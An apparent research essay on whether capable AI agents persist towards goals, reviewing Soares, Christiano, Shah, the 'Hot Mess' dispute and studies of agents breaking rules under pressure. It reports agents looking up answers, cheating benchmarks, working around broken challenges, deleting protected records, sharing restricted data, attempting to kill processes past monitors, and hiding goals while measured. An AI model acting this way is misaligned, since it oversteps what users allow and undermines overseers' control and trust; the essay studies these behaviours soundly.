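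Raising the effort setting also made GPT-5.6-sol more likely to look up the answer. The original version of these tasks left the correct solution in the project's history, and the model looked it up in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at a much higher setting, "xhigh". When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to find the answer online in 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. Changing one setting can therefore make the same model both more persistent and more inclined to look for a solution instead of working one out.

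Greater effort didn't always bring more success. On Terminal-Bench, raising GPT-5.6-sol's effort setting from high to xhigh let it solve five more tasks, but it failed eight that it had solved before. Each task ran only once per setting, so this could be chance, but it shows why results at the highest setting aren't a safe estimate of full capability. To compare model generations fairly, researchers would have to test each model at several settings. Otherwise, a change in the default setting could look like a change in the model's objective.

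### Looking for the agent's beliefs

An agent may also do badly because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The model could always see the whole grid.

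The model made more wrong moves as the grids got larger and had more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association was competing with the objective in the prompt.

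They then trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to decode what the model represented in each square. The probe was right about 70% of the time. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was less accurate about walls. The researchers worked out which moves would have been best if the decoded maps had been true. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

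The share may be too high because an agent has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every grid size. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the probe must output a single position even when the model's representation is blurred. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but also made any move more likely to count as right.

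In the mazes, where walls most often force a detour, the decoded maps accounted for only 37.4% of the wrong moves. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered its internal activity in all layers at once.

This experiment provides little evidence about giving up, because the model had no option to quit. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route required. The experiment does show that an observer could mistake a wrong belief for a weak objective.

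### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score only shows how well a formal model of an agent fits the system it describes. They mainly criticise a measure that counts a system as goal-directed if assuming it pursues a goal predicts its behaviour well. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering at random. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory avoid some problems of this kind, because it compares what an agent does with what it is able to do.

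Another of their objections does apply to the blocks tasks. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and it is hard to tell which from the player's behaviour. A model that builds a 16.5 cm tower may be aiming for the tallest tower, or for a fairly tall one in a few steps. It scores 0.5 on the first objective but might score 1 on the second. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they only measure directedness towards the goal in the prompt, and that training models to be brief could reduce this directedness. A low score is therefore evidence that a model did less than it could for the stated objective, but the model may have been pursuing a different one.

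Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking inside the model. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in many different ways, though they concede that the classifier's design may explain the result. Reading the activity of a single model, as Arghal and colleagues did, also seems easier than comparing the raw weights of separately trained networks. But the positions and planned moves they decoded don't reveal V.

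One could reply that a measure can be useful without being objective in this strong sense, as long as it predicts what agents do. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measure only where those assumptions are reasonable. The consistent rankings in the blocks tasks are modest evidence of predictive value.

In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measured four tendencies, including risk aversion and the readiness to answer without knowing, using questions easy enough that ability should hardly matter. Their estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining them with measures of capability worked better than using either alone. In their model, a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task, and success is most likely between a lower and an upper limit set for that task. Persistence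 wasn't among the four tendencies, but it would fit this pattern, since an agent can fail by stopping too soon or by continuing for too long.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe how agents' behaviour changes under different constraints in realistic simulations. They suggest looking for persistence, among other features. This avoids any claim about goals inside the agent, but researchers would still have to decide which outcome an agent must keep pursuing to count as persistent.

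## Does skill at long tasks bring steadier pursuit of a goal?

The cost model keeps the objective fixed and describes when a detour becomes worth taking. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argues that the pursuit of goals itself will become steadier as AI systems get better at long tasks.

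Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and thought this should change the minds of those who had predicted goal-driven agents. He pointed out that the models of the time were also poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and called the two observations "more-or-less the same fact".

### From long tasks to steady pursuit

In a long task, an agent has to bring about a particular outcome in a complicated world, and it can't foresee everything that will go wrong. If each obstacle sent it off towards a new target, it would rarely reach the one it started with. So an agent that reliably completes long tasks must get past many kinds of obstacles and return to the same target after each one.

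Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense and makes no claim about what happens inside the agent. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting comes in degrees and is close to what Nagel meant by plasticity and persistence.

Small lapses in pursuing a goal compound over a long task, just as small errors at each step do. To keep to its goal through a whole task half the time, an agent needs about a 96.6% chance of returning to the goal after each obstacle if there are 20 obstacles, and 99.3% if there are 100. An agent that completes half of its tasks with 100 obstacles must therefore return to its goal after almost every obstacle.

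In the cost argument, by contrast, a weaker agent would take the same detours as a stronger one if both had the same V and the same expected cost. Soares gives a reason to expect the stronger agent to persist more even then, which is that weak agents fail to finish long tasks partly because they drift away from the target. In the cost model, an agent drifts when its V drops to zero partway through the task.

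Longer time horizons are compatible with Soares's claim but don't establish it, because a new model may succeed by meeting fewer obstacles.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target an agent pursues need not be the one its developers trained it on. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but what those humans wanted was good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The invention of birth control made it clear that they had never been pursuing descendants as such. Soares thinks an AI could similarly end up with a mix of goals that merely correlated with success in training. It would then treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

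### Does the goal belong to the model or to the prompt?

Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method for training models on human feedback, disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that if a system is good at working out which action would produce the most X, and does just as well with Y when asked for Y, it may have no lasting goal of its own. Its users can control what it pursues by changing the prompt, whereas arguments about AI risk usually depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought much of the force of Soares's conclusion came from switching between two senses of "wanting": pursuing whatever goal the prompt sets, and having a goal that people can't control or test.

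An agent can work persistently toward a goal and still let it go when the user no longer wants it. The agent with the missing spreadsheet, for example, might go to great lengths to rebuild the file and write the summary, then delete both without resistance when the user says they are no longer needed.

Other commenters quoted an earlier reply in which Soares argued that the real world is too chaotic for anyone to write out a complete plan in advance. A biologist can't list what to do after every possible result of every experiment, so the plan would have to include someone who keeps reasoning as the results come in. But as another commenter pointed out, we could ask a model at every step which action would best serve X. The model would answer a series of separate questions, and the software around it would supply the same X each time.

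That is roughly how a harness works, so part of an agent's steadiness may come from the harness. One commenter suggested that we might find no worrying goal in the model alone but find one in the model and harness together. Anyone the agent affects has reason to care about the combined system. For a forecast, though, the source of the steadiness matters, because a developer can change the harness without changing the model. The controller that tracked progress in PushBench was one such change.

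A system may also pursue a goal steadily in only one kind of situation. Soares treats a chess program as a limited example of wanting, because it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent moves. A critic replied that the program does nothing to stop someone who flips the board over. Another commenter noted that many human goals form and dissolve without any effort to preserve them, much as a pie business opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't.

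*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a reason this could remain true of quite capable systems. It contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a general reasoning ability serves a separate goal, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts could fail in the cryptocurrency market. A messy agent might likewise persist well on tasks similar to its training but falter on unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith still expects broadly capable AIs to reason flexibly about means and ends, and he notes that messy agents can seek power too, as humans do.

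In a later review of Soares's post, Steven Byrnes accepted its central point that investors who want an AI that can run a company and safety researchers who fear an AI that pursues long-term goals are concerned with the same property, so progress for the investors is bad news for the researchers. But he didn't think the post showed that the outcome must be bad. An agent might also want to act with integrity, and put this before the task when the two conflict. Its drive to finish the task might not extend to betraying its users in new situations. People could also keep humans in the loop instead of building agents that pursue long-term goals by themselves.

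Soares seems right that a whole system, including its harness, can complete tasks full of obstacles only if it keeps returning to its target. But this doesn't show that the system will keep pursuing that target once the prompt is gone.

### What training over a limited period rewards

Whether a goal outlasts the task may depend on the period over which training rewards the model. In a June 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the safety researcher Rohin Shah supposed that developers would run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". By default, he would expect a model to learn to take any opportunity to score highly by the end of that period, including by cheating. A goal such as taking over the world would require a much longer horizon.

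Shah accepts that a model trained to deceive on short tasks might also deceive over longer ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't expect it by default. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah considers it plausible enough to justify significant work on preventing it.

Suppose a model values only its score at the end of a week. A two-day detour could be well worth taking if its benefit came on day six, but would be worth nothing if the benefit came on day ten, however easy the detour was. Such a model might be extremely persistent within the week, including in ways its developers don't want, but have no reason to continue afterwards. Shah's view is therefore compatible with much of what Soares expects during a task.

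Shah infers the limit from what training rewards, not from an experiment, and longer training runs would move it. OpenAI has described models that act on their own for days or even weeks, but it was referring to how people use them, not to how long each training episode lasts.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Soares and Shah both worry about capable agents that pursue the wrong goal. A capable agent could also fail because it doesn't pursue any goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of failure dominates as tasks get longer and models get larger.

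They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all errors are consistent and 1 if none are.

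The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software in SWE-bench Verified, and answered questions about AI risk, such as whether they would accept changes to their training. On one question about disconnecting the model, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every run.

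Across all of these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long reasoning might just be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had about the same accuracy as the shorter half, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Raising the models' reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and usually made their errors slightly more consistent. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives models more chance to backtrack and correct mistakes.

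Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than smaller ones on both easy and hard general-knowledge questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. The networks did better as they grew, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps. This is a toy experiment, but it bears closely on Soares's argument because the researchers tried to separate having the right target from moving towards it steadily.

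They therefore predict that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal the AI was never trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they worry that consistent errors would come to dominate. That exception covers the cheating Shah expects by default.

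### Why a persistent agent can make inconsistent errors

Error-incoherence compares the results of separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent kept going within any of them. Suppose an agent attempts the sales summary ten times. Each time, it rebuilds the missing spreadsheet and finishes the summary, but it gets a different figure wrong. Its errors are inconsistent, although it persisted in every run. Another agent that stops at the first error message all ten times fails consistently without ever persisting.

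The software tasks show why the overall error rate matters too. Hägele and colleagues recorded only whether each test passed or failed. If an agent passes a test in a share y of its runs, their formula gives

error = 1 − y, bias² = (1 − y)², variance = y(1 − y),

so its error-incoherence on that test is simply y, the pass rate. An agent that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, and one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9. The variance is 0.09 in both cases, but bias² falls from 0.81 to 0.01. By this measure, the second agent's errors are far more incoherent, yet it reaches the result nine times as often.

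An agent that never passes the test scores 0, even if it fails in a different way each time. For a set of tests, error-incoherence is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the agent often fails. So when it rises with the number of actions, the agent's failures come more from tests it passes in other runs. An agent that sometimes gave up and sometimes finished would produce this pattern, but so would one that always kept going and sometimes made a mistake.

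### The dispute over the results

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) illustrates the point about error rates with an extreme example, a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Nearly all of this model's error is inconsistent, but it hardly ever fails. RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any goal the model pursued that it wasn't trained to pursue would not be consistent between copies of the model or over time.

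The experiments support the part about copies better than the part about time, because they show that results vary more between long runs than between short ones, but not that an agent changes its target during a run. Another member of the team accepted that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team had not studied whether the errors within a single run resemble each other.

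RobertM also objected to how the paper presented its results on size, because larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He included the small networks and a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. The survey records impressions, so it is weak evidence about how AI agents fail. He also stated the claim more cautiously, saying that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on a fixed task more coherent. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues likewise call the relationship between intelligence and coherence inconsistent,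 and describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

They also disagreed about an AI that hides a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein argued that it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome and so count as bias. RobertM worried that it would look friendly while anyone was measuring it. Both could be right, because the measure would detect such an agent only if the test gave it a reason to act on its goal.

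Even the finding that error-incoherence rises with length has a possible alternative explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that only a few of the answers to a question may have short plausible arguments for them, while more could have long ones. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the question, whichever model answered it. This seems more likely for multiple-choice questions than for software repair, where error-incoherence also rose with length.

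*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may fail because it lost track of important information, never looked for it, or had it and chose badly. Researchers could restore the information just before the decision, or give the agent an explicit way to ask for more, and check which failures disappear. The critique predicts that lost information causes most of the inconsistency in long runs. If so, better memory could make later agents steadier without changing what they value, as Soares would expect.

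### Which observations would favour each side?

Researchers could test Soares's argument against the cost argument by giving an older and a newer model an obstacle with a detour that is equally easy for both, such as a single command that each can write reliably. The models would need similar training on long tasks. If they value the objective equally, the cost argument predicts that they will behave alike. Soares's argument predicts that the newer model will return to the task more often, especially after several interruptions and without reminders from the harness.

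Changing the objective halfway through a task would test Christiano's reply. If agents that are very good at long tasks drop the old objective as soon as the user replaces it, that would support his view that they pursue what the prompt asks for. If they keep working towards the old objective, or carry it into unrelated tasks, that would be evidence of a more lasting goal.

Researchers could test Shah's view by comparing copies of one model trained on episodes of different lengths. They could offer each copy a larger gain after the episode ends in exchange for a lower score now. If the copies always refused, that would support his view, whereas accepting would mean that their goals extend beyond the period that training rewarded.

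Repeating the *Hot Mess* experiments on current models would be more informative if researchers reported bias and variance separately and tracked what agents did within each run. The results would favour Hägele and colleagues' prediction if the remaining failures led to unrelated results, and Soares's if agents increasingly reached the same unintended outcome by different routes. GPT-5's varied shortcuts in ImpossibleBench somewhat resemble the pattern Soares predicts, but those tests rewarded the wrong thing, and in that case Hägele and colleagues also expect consistent errors.

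## Can a trained readiness to stop survive growth in capability?

Low persistence could carry over to stronger agents if training taught the weaker ones to stop. A weak agent might report a missing spreadsheet because rebuilding it would take too many attempts, and a stronger model that can rebuild it in one step no longer has that reason to stop. But if the weak agent reports it because its developers rewarded reporting, the stronger model may stop for the same reason, since the decision didn't depend on how hard the spreadsheet was to rebuild.

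Developers can repeat this training with every generation, and they have a commercial reason to, since few companies want software to improvise when it handles their sales figures. But the training only works if it teaches a model to stop without ruining its ability to solve hard problems. The model must also remain ready to stop when continuing becomes easier or more rewarding.

### Can developers reward giving up separately?

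Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, doubted that a trained readiness to stop can survive growth in capability. In a 2024 essay, he argued that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not spare Earth even a little sunlight. Like Soares, he thinks the ability to solve hard problems comes with relentless pursuit. He wrote that an easygoing AI that can't solve hard problems is not the most profitable AI possible, so OpenAI would keep trying to build a more profitable one.

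One of Yudkowsky's examples was o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It was given a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise where the goal is to obtain a hidden piece of text. The software it needed was broken, which should have made the challenge unwinnable, but o1 found a way to win. Yudkowsky argued that o1 answers difficult questions by trying, reflecting, backing up and trying again, and that no equally simple version would do all this but give up when the software was broken. Similarly, he argued that someone could build a version of the chess program Stockfish that lets its opponent have a pawn or two once it is certain to win, but that this version wouldn't be simpler to build.

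A commenter replied that such a program is sometimes simpler to build. HexHex plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Its developers rewarded it for winning but not for winning quickly, and it often plays many extra moves when it could finish the game at once. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, once lost games by passing too early. Its opponent set up positions in which KataGo would have controlled most of the board if play had continued. KataGo estimated that it would probably win whether it moved or passed, so it passed. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game, and won because of a quirk in the scoring rules.

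Another commenter brought up videos by the Go player Michael Redmond about games that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against itself. The winning side might lead by 1.5 or 2.5 points with 20 moves left but finish only half a point ahead, the smallest possible margin. Its careless moves never cost it the game, but the commenter had heard that Go programs trained to win by as many points as possible are vicious.

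These games show that a very strong program need not pursue more than its training rewarded. AlphaGo's training did not reward extra points, so it would not have led the program to collect them, however easy they became. But AlphaGo and HexHex relaxed only when the win was secure, and KataGo only when it estimated that the win was secure. None gave up on winning because winning was hard. The examples therefore answer Yudkowsky's point about Stockfish better than his point about o1.

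In a separate argument about o1, the first commenter suggested that a problem-solving agent might work in a loop. It assesses the situation, lists possible actions, predicts their results, and either picks one or gives up. If it acts, it compares the result with its prediction and starts again. A relentless agent leans very strongly against giving up when it makes that choice. If human raters identified runs in which they would have preferred the agent to give up, developers could reward giving up in similar situations. The commenter expected this training to carry over to new situations and do little harm to performance elsewhere.

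On this view, an agent that pursues its objective within reasonable limits would be nearly as effective as one that pursues it without limits. It might also sell better, because businesses would rather hear why a goal can't be achieved in a straightforward way than have an agent reach it by some bizarre plan. The commenter added that o1's workaround is a fairly normal move in this kind of challenge unless the rules forbid it, but conceded that one unrestrained AI with a goal such as taking over the world could threaten humanity's existence if it were much more capable than all other AIs.

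Neither side had tested whether developers can train an agent to give up with so little loss. The agent would have to tell tasks it should abandon from those that only look hopeless until someone solves them. HexHex's developers had trouble with a simpler adjustment. They penalised long routes to victory, but the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse, depending on its size. They thought they had probably not found the right balance. However, GPT-5 cheated far less in ImpossibleBench when it could flag a task for a human, which suggests that much of its persistence was separate from its skill.

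### A rule or a preference?

Even if training makes an agent reluctant to break rules, a stronger agent may still break them. Suppose the only way around an obstacle breaks a rule. The agent might, for example, need a database that the user told it not to open. Let b be how strongly the agent prefers not to break the rule, measured on the same scale as V and c. If it breaks the rule on every attempt, the expected cost of success rises from c/p to

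(c + b)/p.

Suppose an agent values completing a task at V = 100, and its dislike of breaking a rule adds a penalty of b = 60 to each attempt. A weak agent spends 10 units of effort per attempt and succeeds half the time, so its expected effort and penalty total (10 + 60)/0.5 = 140. This exceeds V, so it stops. A stronger agent with the same objective and the same dislike of breaking the rule spends 5 units per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. Its expected total is (5 + 60)/0.9, or about 72, so it breaks the rule. The weak agent complied partly because it would have needed more attempts.

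If b is 120, greater capability makes no difference. Even an agent whose attempts always worked and took no effort would have to give up 120 to gain something worth 100. A preference can therefore survive any growth in capability if it outweighs the value of the objective. But if the same stronger agent had an objective worth 200, it would expect to give up about 139 to achieve it, so it would break the rule.

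An agent with a strict rule discards every route that breaks the rule before it compares the rest, so neither an easier detour nor a more valuable objective can make it reconsider them. It could still become more persistent as it improved, because it might find more routes that the rule allows.

An observer can't distinguish a strict rule from a strong preference until the agent has an objective valuable enough to outweigh the preference. A model with a perfect record of stopping during routine work might have either.

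Strict rules also have weaknesses. An agent that doesn't realise a rule applies will break it, however firmly it holds the rule. A more capable agent should be better at noticing when a rule applies, but it may also find routes the rule's author never imagined. OpenAI points out that every step in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. If an agent can never be certain that an action is allowed, a ban on any risk of breaking a rule would stop nearly all its work. It therefore has to judge which risks are small enough to ignore, and a valuable objective could influence that judgement.

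### What developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude models should behave, combines rules with judgement. It sets hard constraints that Claude must follow regardless of its other values. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, though it isn't one. When a client's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

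When Claude gives up on all or part of a task, Anthropic wants it to do so openly. Claude doesn't always have to explain its reasons, but it shouldn't hand in poor work while implying it is the best it can do. If it follows this instruction, researchers can at least see when it has stopped trying.

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to stop at every difficulty, either. The faults it lists include checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks and failing to consider alternatives to refusing outright. A model that followed the constitution more closely than its predecessor might therefore persist more in routine work but still stop when continuing would harm someone.

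Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct places human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This reads more like a strict rule than a preference because it makes no exception for valuable tasks. The draft is supposed to guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so the behaviour of current models can't show whether it works.

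Writing a strict rule into a document doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it as a strict rule. Training rewards behaviour in a limited set of situations, and a model could do well in all of them with a preference only just strong enough to outweigh the objectives it met there.

### Retraining a model that kept going

OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, which had often kept trying where earlier models stopped. It then tried to make the model more restrained by training it to remember instructions better over long runs. The company reports that the resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts", meaning that it behaved as intended for longer, but gives no figures.

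If this is right, improving one capability made the model more restrained. Better memory should therefore help a trained readiness to stop last through longer tasks. This would work against the effect of easier detours, though it wouldn't help with a model that remembers a rule and breaks it anyway.

OpenAI made several other changes at the same time, so the benefit of the retraining is hard to isolate. It built new tests from the incidents it had seen, gave users a better view of long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It tested the monitoring by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop,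 but the command timed out.

This replay tested the safeguards as well as the retraining. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its actions vary from run to run and OpenAI couldn't recreate the situations perfectly. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That is encouraging, but a monitor that pauses runs can produce a good record even if the model is as inclined to continue as before.

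### Restraint under pressure to finish

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) at NAVER AI Lab, part of the South Korean internet company NAVER, measured agents' restraint on three office tasks that could be completed only by breaking a documented rule. One was to bring a store of records under its size limit, which required deleting records that the company had to keep for legal reasons. Another was to release new software that the responsible manager had not yet approved. The third was to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data the privacy policy didn't allow the agent to share. The agent could always stop, report the problem and leave everything intact.

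Such conflicts also occur outside designed experiments. Lee and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to solve security tasks in an evaluation. Some of those tasks may have had no solution.

Each task ran with and without extra pressure to persist. The extra pressure was an instruction to see the task through, plus up to six reminders when the agent tried to stop with the goal unmet. The harness already included an instruction to keep working until the task was complete, so agents were under some pressure even in the runs without the extra pressure. An automatic check of the final files and settings determined whether the agent had broken a rule.

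Under the extra pressure, the share of runs with violations rose in all four models, from 29.2% to 58.3% overall. It rose from 38.9% to 68.8% in the three open models combined, and from zero to 27.1% in the one commercial model, gpt-5.6-luna.

The researchers then left the pressure in place and added a scripted user, who could reply each time the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The silent user gave no response, the assenting user said to continue, and the delegating user expressed trust and told the agent to handle it. The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

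| Condition | Violations, three open models | Violations, gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| No user, no added pressure | 38.9% | 0% |
| No user, added pressure | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user, added pressure | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Assenting user, added pressure | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Delegating user, added pressure | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user, added pressure | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that only the questioning user brought violations back to roughly the level without added pressure. In the open models, though, the violation rate fell by more than 20 percentage points even with the silent user. It fell by only another 5.5 points with the questioning user, a difference that could easily be chance with 144 runs in each condition. All four user conditions included regular interruptions and a one-time request for approval before the agent first changed a file or database. The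 interruptions themselves may have made the agents more careful. The delegating user seems to have cancelled that benefit in the open models, but not in gpt-5.6-luna.

The questions may also have worked as a hint. Lee and colleagues wrote them without mentioning safety, but a user who asks whether the agent is confident might seem to have noticed a mistake.

Asking an agent to record its reasons also reduced violations without a user. Lee and colleagues told three of the models, including gpt-5.6-luna, to keep notes on what each decision was based on. Violations fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% for the questioning user in the same models. With notes, gpt-5.6-luna's rate fell to 2.1%. But gpt-oss-20b's stayed at 54.2% even though it wrote notes in every run, so writing down a reason evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will reconsider it.

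### A clean record that didn't hold

Without added pressure, gpt-5.6-luna broke no rule in 48 runs. With the pressure, it broke the rule in 11 of 16 runs of the records task and 2 of 16 runs of the customer-list task. On those two tasks, its restraint was more like a preference than the strict rule that the runs without pressure might have suggested. It never released the unapproved software under any of the six conditions, so a single model may hold some rules much more firmly than others. But 16 runs per condition are too few to rule out occasional violations, and stronger pressure might have led it to break that rule too.

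The cost model offers an explanation, since an instruction not to leave the task unfinished may raise V by making stopping less acceptable. But the agents may also have taken the instruction as permission to break the rules. Developers often train models to prioritize a user's instructions over text in files, which protects against malicious commands hidden in documents. In these tasks, the documents contained legitimate rules that conflicted with the user's instruction, so an agent that broke a rule may have been prioritizing the user as it was trained to do.

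Lee and colleagues also gave the three open models a separate set of hard optimisation problems, which they could solve without breaking any rules. The same pressure to persist raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. So pressure made the agents more useful on these problems but also made them break more rules on the other tasks, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But solution quality stopped improving after the fourth reminder, and the questioning user did not lower it. This suggests that users can restrain an agent without making it worse at legitimate work, though it doesn't show that training can do the same.

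Lee and colleagues varied the pressure and the user but not the capability of any one model, so these results don't show how restraint changes with capability. gpt-5.6-luna had the lowest violation rates, but its restraint can't be credited to greater capability, because the model came from a different developer than two of the three open models and was presumably trained differently from all three. The study also added persistence through the harness, whereas OpenAI's long-running model acquired its persistence in training.

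The open models were also well able to break the rules, since under pressure they did so in 47 of 48 runs of the software-release task. Greater capability would hardly have made that detour more feasible for them. To test whether restraint survives growth in capability, researchers would need rule-breaking detours that are difficult for a weaker model but easy for a stronger one. They would have to train both models in the same way on when to stop, then gradually raise the value of finishing the task until one of them broke the rule.

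## What does an agent's giving up show about its objective?

In the cost model, if an agent stops at an obstacle, V is no higher than its expected cost of success, c/p, because otherwise it would have continued. For a weak agent, this limit is so high that it rules out few values of V.

In the 20-step detour example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an expected cost of about 24, so if it stops, V is below about 24. If a 90% reliable agent stops, V is below 164, and if an 80% reliable agent stops, V is below about 1,735. Suppose we had thought beforehand that V was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. Seeing the 99% agent stop would rule out 88% of that range, compared with 18% for the 90% agent and none for the 80% agent. An agent with no chance of success would stop regardless of V.

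Any attempts the agent makes before it stops also put a lower bound on V. The agent that wasn't sure its task was solvable made four attempts. It lost 0.5 on each one and, if the task was solvable, had a 50% chance of solving it each time. The fourth attempt was worth making only if V was above 9, and a fifth would have been worth making if V was above 17. Anyone who knew what the agent lost per attempt and what it believed could therefore place V between 9 and 17 (it was 10). If the agent had made no attempts, they could have concluded only that V was below 2.

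Researchers can look for a similar switching point when an agent has other goals to choose from. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) estimated how valuable abandoning a goal had to be before a model was as likely to abandon it as to persist. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people, while other models were either far more or far less willing to switch. GPT-5 was more reluctant to switch than people were, and so completed fewer goals on average. An agent's threshold for switching can therefore be so high that it persists when switching would achieve more.

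### The costs and chances an agent believes in

An agent acts on its own estimates of c and p, so when it stops, it shows that V is below its estimate of c/p. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. If c is 10, c/p is about 45 at the real success rate but only 13 at the predicted one. If such an agent stopped, that would mean V was below 13, so overconfidence makes stopping more informative about V.

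Overestimating the effort has the opposite effect. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents in separate runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too high for 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's for 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's for 63%. Sol typically overestimated by a factor of about three. If it overestimated the time for a detour by the same factor, and time was the detour's main cost, the ceiling on V would be about three times as high as the real cost implied. Nobody has checked whether agents use such forecasts when they decide to stop.

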